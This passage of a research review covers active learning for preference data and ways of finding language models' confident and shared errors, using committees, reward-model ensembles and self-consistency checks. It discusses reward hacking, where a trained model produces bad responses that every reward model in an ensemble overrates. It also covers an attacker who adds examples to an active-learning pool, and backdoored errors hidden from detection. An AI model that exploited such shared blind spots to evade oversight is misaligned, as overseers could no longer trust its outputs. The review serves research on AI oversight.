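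Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On general instructions, with the full GPT-5 as judge, the win rate was 54.7 percent with random choice and 49.0 percent with active selection, so the actively trained model did no better than its starting version. Each round of active selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

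Active selection did better in some unstable settings. When the two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, random choice reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 percentage points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. Active selection also had the higher win rate, 76 percent to 55. But these are averages of three runs whose win rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may sometimes prevent a collapse, but that its overhead is hard to justify as a default.

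Other recent studies report gains over random choice. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) select pairs by their gradients, which describe how training on a pair would change the model's weights, and favour pairs whose gradients are unlike those of the pairs already chosen. They trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarization and long answers to questions, adding 50 labels per round. Their method generally earned higher average rewards than random choice and two other active methods, although on one model and task it had no clear lead by the last round.

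*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) adds examples that the model labels itself to those selected for outside checking. For each question, the model writes eight responses and treats the most common answer as the better one. GPT-5, with access to the correct answers, checks 300 pairs of responses per round. Some come from questions where the eight responses disagree most, and others from questions where the responses agree but the question is unlike those the model is known to answer correctly. The model trains on these pairs and on its own more consistent labels, and writes new questions that resemble ones it has solved. After four rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 43.6 percent of a set of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 34.6 percent for random choice and 36.6 percent for selection by entropy.

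Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for pairs whose better response is still in doubt. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a linear function that scores its internal representations of the responses. For each pair, they calculate an estimated difference in score and a margin of error, then query the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|.

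A pair with an estimate of 2 and a margin of 1.5 scores −0.5, because the sign of the difference is already clear. A second pair, with an estimate of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, scores 0.1, and a third, with an estimate of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, scores 0.3. The rule therefore selects the third pair. Uncertainty sampling would select the second, and a rule that queries the widest margin would select the first.

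Over 50 runs on a public set of human preferences, this rule predicted held-out choices more accurately on average than random choice and four other methods. Plain uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained scores to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two judge models rated these picks higher on average than those of every other method, though some confidence intervals included zero.

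### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the rule selects | Labels | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then the largest reward gaps | About 10,000 pairs | Lower average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradients unlike those already chosen | 50 a round | Generally higher average reward |
| Xu and colleagues | Inconsistent answers and unfamiliar questions, plus self-labelled data | 1,200 over four rounds | 1 to 10 points more accurate after four rounds |
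| Zhao and Jun | Pairs whose better response is still in doubt | Batches of 50 | More accurate predictions of human choices |

The negative result concerns a rule that selects pairs with large reward gaps, which is nearly the opposite of selecting close calls. Under DPO, if the reward gap is g, the model assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)) to the judge preferring the higher-reward response. If the judge does prefer it, the strength of the update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^g). This factor is 0.5 for a tie. For a gap of 4, it is 0.018 if the judge agrees with the model and 0.982 if the judge disagrees, which has a probability of only 1.8 percent under the model. If that probability is right, the average update is about 14 times weaker than for a tie. Selecting large gaps therefore helps mainly when the model is often confidently wrong.

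Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a reward-gap rule they tested did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama 2. Early in training, a large gap can be a sign of a mistaken preference, but later most pairs with a large gap are ones the model already ranks correctly.

Much of CoAct's advantage over random choice comes from its self-labelled data and new questions rather than from selection. When Xu and colleagues removed both, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 43.6 to 36.4 percent, so selection alone accounted for 1.8 of the 9 points that separated CoAct from random choice. Selection alone gave no improvement on harder mathematics (11.95 percent against 12.07) and a gain of 3.9 points on physics.

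The effect of the selection method also depends on how strong the starting model is. On school mathematics, the gap between the best and worst methods was 9 points for the Llama model, which began at 24 percent, but only 1.3 points for a Qwen model that began at 88 percent. Lin and colleagues also observed that selection methods perform more alike on larger models. The models trained in these four studies had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the studies don't show whether selection still helps with much larger ones.

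Zhao and Jun's result comes from an easier learning problem, because only the linear scoring function changes and its margins of error are easy to calculate. Higher accuracy on that problem doesn't necessarily make a language model's responses much better, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal responses does little harm.

Their theory does require the learner to rank every pair correctly, which is a stricter goal than doing well on average. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with its own feature, and the true difference in score is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that always queries the widest margin needs about 10,000 labels, while theirs needs about 200. But the number of labels still grows at least in proportion to the number of unrelated features, so a question unlike all the others, such as question 700, would need its own label.

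### Average scores and rare errors

Nearly all these experiments measure average performance, which is little help in detecting rare errors. Mussmann and Liang tested their classifiers on 3,000 examples per data set. If a model is wrong on one input in 100,000, a random test set of that size has a 3 percent chance of including an error. Even then, it would change the measured accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, far less than the usual variation between runs. With the 100 test prompts that Lin and colleagues used, the chance of including an error is 0.1 percent.

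A method can raise the average without ever querying question 700. So although random choice matches active selection on average, it would not necessarily find the harmful error sooner.

When the judge is another model, even the average can be misleading. In one run by Oh and colleagues, the Gemma model's responses to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero. The judge still preferred these empty responses to the starting model's more than 70 percent of the time.

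An experimenter would have to plant an error in a known place to measure what matters in Christiano's problem, then count the labels each method uses before it queries that error. Bu and colleagues' study of rare features comes closest to this test, because their analysis allows a test set in which the rare feature has any frequency the experimenter chooses.

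## Experiments on confident mistakes and mistakes that models share

Uncertainty sampling misses a model's confident errors, and query by committee misses errors that all the committee's members share. Models make both kinds of error even without an adversary. Researchers have measured how common these errors are and tried other ways of finding them.

### Paying people to find a model's mistakes

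In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones, someone checking random pages must look at about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged by mistake. Checking the pages the classifier is least sure about turns up more errors, but not the confident ones.

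The researchers instead paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Early versions went badly because workers sent in the errors that were easiest to find, harmless pages flagged as hateful, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. In the final version, workers looked for one kind of error at a time and saw the classifier's answer immediately. They earned more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake, up to 50 cents.

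For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, the classifier mislabeled 27 percent of the workers' submissions and 9 percent of the sample. For adult content, it mislabeled 25 and 16 percent. It had been 100 percent confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses.

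These percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. They could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the count leaves out the pages they tried and dropped.

The errors that workers found also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified the rest fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more information by showing them simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions.

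Paid workers are an imperfect version of the search oracle, because they may miss counterexamples that exist.

### Searching among confident predictions

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for confident mistakes, so people only had to label examples. In their example, a classifier is trained on photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. It can learn to tell them apart by colour, and will then confidently call a white dog a cat.

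Their method uses only the model's answers and confidence scores, along with the features of each example, so it works on an opaque predictor.

1. Collect the examples to which the model confidently gives one chosen label, such as "cat".
2. Group them by similar features and similar confidence.
3. Query one random example from each group.
4. From then on, query a random example from the group with the highest score. The score is the group's average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels.

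The method receives a reward of 1 for finding an error, minus a penalty for the label. If we ignore that penalty and an adjustment for examples already used up, a group's score after 100 labels is its error rate plus a bonus of √(2 ln 100 / n), where n is the number of labels in the group. A group with 20 errors in 40 labels scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. A group with one error in five labels scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the method tries that group next.

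Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three collections of text and one of cat and dog photographs, labelling a fifth of the confident predictions. They measured how far the method's reward fell short of that of a search that always picks the best group, rather than the number of errors found. On the photographs, the shortfall was smaller than for choosing at random or querying the least confident of these predictions. The method repeatedly chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely chose white cats.

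The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. Question 700 violates the first assumption because the predictor gets all of its neighbours right, so labelling any of them makes the group seem less likely to contain errors.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) later applied a similar search to language models. Within a fixed budget of queries, its method searches a large knowledge base, first by document and then by paragraph, for areas where the model makes more errors. It found 26.7 percent more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier automated method, at a ninth of the cost per error, and about 41 times as many errors as another earlier method. The errors also showed patterns common to several families of models.

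### One model, the same mistake every time

People often judge a language model's confidence by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that this check misses. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

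Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that flags answers when the samples vary in meaning. They measured the chance that it rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is almost unavoidable because self-consistent errors have no variation to measure.

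*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that, in five open-weight models, a stable preference for one wrong answer on each question was enough to explain why samples agreed on wrong answers. Drawing more samples is unlikely to help, because they would only confirm that preference.

On hard questions these errors can be very common. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 29 percent of the questions in an expert-level medical test, and 79 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong, which is about 23 percent of the whole test. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers examined. Retrieving evidence against an answer and showing it to the model overturned 14 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. A learner could therefore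 query the questions whose answers change, but this would miss most of the wrong answers.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model can expose such an error only if it answers differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

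Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which also counts how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Let p1(o) and p2(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o, a1 and a2 the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m the number of options. Then

observed agreement = average over all questions of Σ p1(o) · p2(o)

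chance agreement = a1 · a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. They are both wrong on 10 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 percent of all questions, so their overlap by Kim and colleagues' measure is 60 percent. They agree on 76 percent of questions, and independent models would agree on 65.3 percent, so CAPA is 0.31.

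Both studies found that overlap rises with capability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA on both question sets, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Using a statistical model of the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated an overlap of 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Part of the increase may be harmless, because some wrong options are nearly right and accurate models may prefer those.

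Shared mistakes also matter when a model replaces the human labeller. Kim and colleagues point out that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The learner then gets wrong labels on the examples where correct labels would help it most.

More recent tests show similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for using agreement between models as a check, describes six cases where four models were wrong for the same reason. In one, all four gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

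### What overlap does to a committee

In the example with two models, the first is wrong on 20 percent of questions. If the second model's errors were independent, it would give the same wrong answer on 6.7 percent of those questions, and the models would disagree on the other 93 percent. With the measured overlap, it gives the same wrong answer on 30 percent of them, so the models disagree on 70 percent.

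For larger committees, the overlap between pairs isn't enough to calculate this chance. For example, if every member gets a set of four-option questions wrong, pairs could agree on 60 percent of them in either of two ways. In the first, all the models choose the same wrong option on 40 percent of the questions and choose among the wrong options at random on the rest. In the second, every question has one wrong option that each model independently chooses with a probability of about 75 percent.

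| Members, all wrong | Chance of a split if wrong answers are random | With traps | With tempting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 99% | 59% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% | 94% |

A larger committee helps if wrong options are merely tempting, but hardly at all if they are traps.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a committee of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer.

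Kohli summarizes the overlap as a number of effective votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the models carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2. However many models join the committee, the total cannot exceed 1/φ, or 2.6, unless the newcomers' errors are less correlated.

Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement would work as a query rule. The committee split on 251 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong, so querying every split item would miss only about a tenth of the errors. But the committee also split on 430 items that the majority got right, so a query on a split item would find an error 37 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a random item. Some of the disagreement comes from sentences that people also disagree about.

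The Colombian test has a similarly low share of unanimous errors. A vote among 15 models was wrong on 15.7 percent of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent, so at most about a tenth of the vote's errors were unanimous.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. The language model may learn to produce bad responses that score well, which is known as reward hacking. This setting is closer to Christiano's problem than a benchmark is, because training steers the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members don't overrate the same responses.

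Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order or choice of training data. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

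The ensembles did reduce reward hacking. In one test, reward models selected the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summary with an ordinary one. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90 percent with five pretrained separately.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five hacks that worked on every member of an ensemble. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50 percent of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers. They suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that all the members can extrapolate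 in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since given this a mathematical basis. As an ensemble grows, the trained language model approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. That is the intended result if the members are right on average, but any bias they share remains. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the total error is then 2.24 for one member, 1.34 for the average of five, and 1.02 for the average of 100.

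### Making a committee diverse on purpose

One defense of committees is that most of these failures come from models that are too alike, and developers could choose more varied ones. The reward model results support this, since committees of separately pretrained models performed better than committees with shared pretraining.

Tan and colleagues offer further support. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60 percent overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure covers only multiple-choice questions that both models get wrong, while Tan and colleagues used open-ended answers and counted all of the first model's self-consistent errors.

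They also built a detector that combines the internal states of two models. For a small Qwen model's self-consistent errors on science questions, the detection score rose from 0.825 to 0.879 when they added a large Llama model, and to 0.869 when they added a large Qwen model. Training the detector requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. A committee of the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, less than the full committee of nine. Asking the models to reason step by step also reduced the full committee's worth to 1.9 votes. Kohli estimates that committees of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task.

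Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough. A developer could choose models whose measured errors overlap little, and Kohli calculates that halving the correlation would raise the number of effective votes from nine models to 3.5. But measuring overlap requires labelled errors, so it gives little information about rare questions that nobody has labelled.

None of these studies tried the more direct approach of training the members to disagree wherever the labels allow it. This would approximate the disagreement region of the whole version space. For large neural networks that region covers nearly every input, so the training would need some further restriction.

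### An attacker who adds examples

An attacker who can add examples to the pool can exploit the query rule. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, simulated this with a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sixes. The learner started with ten labelled images and a pool of 190 unlabelled ones. Before each query, the attacker added an image on the current decision boundary, choosing the one whose label was expected to help the classifier least. Some of these images looked like a five and a six superimposed.

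Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's image every time. On average over ten trials, it was the best rule without the attack and the worst with it, even though the labels were consistent with the true boundary. The attack works much like the noisy questions in the constructed example, where the learner used every query on those questions and learned nothing from them.

As a defence, Miller and colleagues mixed two rules. With probability p, the learner queried the example whose label it expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise it used uncertainty sampling. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the error rate under attack and made little difference without one. Using only the expected-improvement rule lowered the error fastest at first, but the classifier then settled on a worse boundary. Random selection did well under attack but poorly without one.

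This result supports mixing in random queries as a safeguard, but the setting is much easier than Christiano's. The pool has 190 real images, so most queries that avoid the attacker's images are useful, whereas a random query from Christiano's list has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the useful one.

### How closely natural errors resemble worst-case ones

Like adversarial errors, errors that models share naturally can't be detected from a model's confidence or a committee's agreement. More capable models don't reliably avoid them, since self-consistent errors persist in larger models and different models' errors overlap more as accuracy rises.

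Natural errors are distributed differently from planted ones. Attenberg and colleagues found errors that followed patterns, so labelling one can help find many others, whereas labels on question 700's neighbours reveal nothing about question 700. In the committees of nine and 15, at least one member also dissented on most natural errors. Unanimous errors were common in Kohli's data, at 2.9 percent of items, so a learner labelling at random would find one after about 34 labels on average. None of the errors in these experiments was as well hidden as a cryptographically planted backdoor.

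But experiments of this size would almost certainly miss a shared error that affects one question in 100,000. Such errors might also cluster and make committee members disagree, or they might be as isolated as question 700. The measured overlap does not show which.
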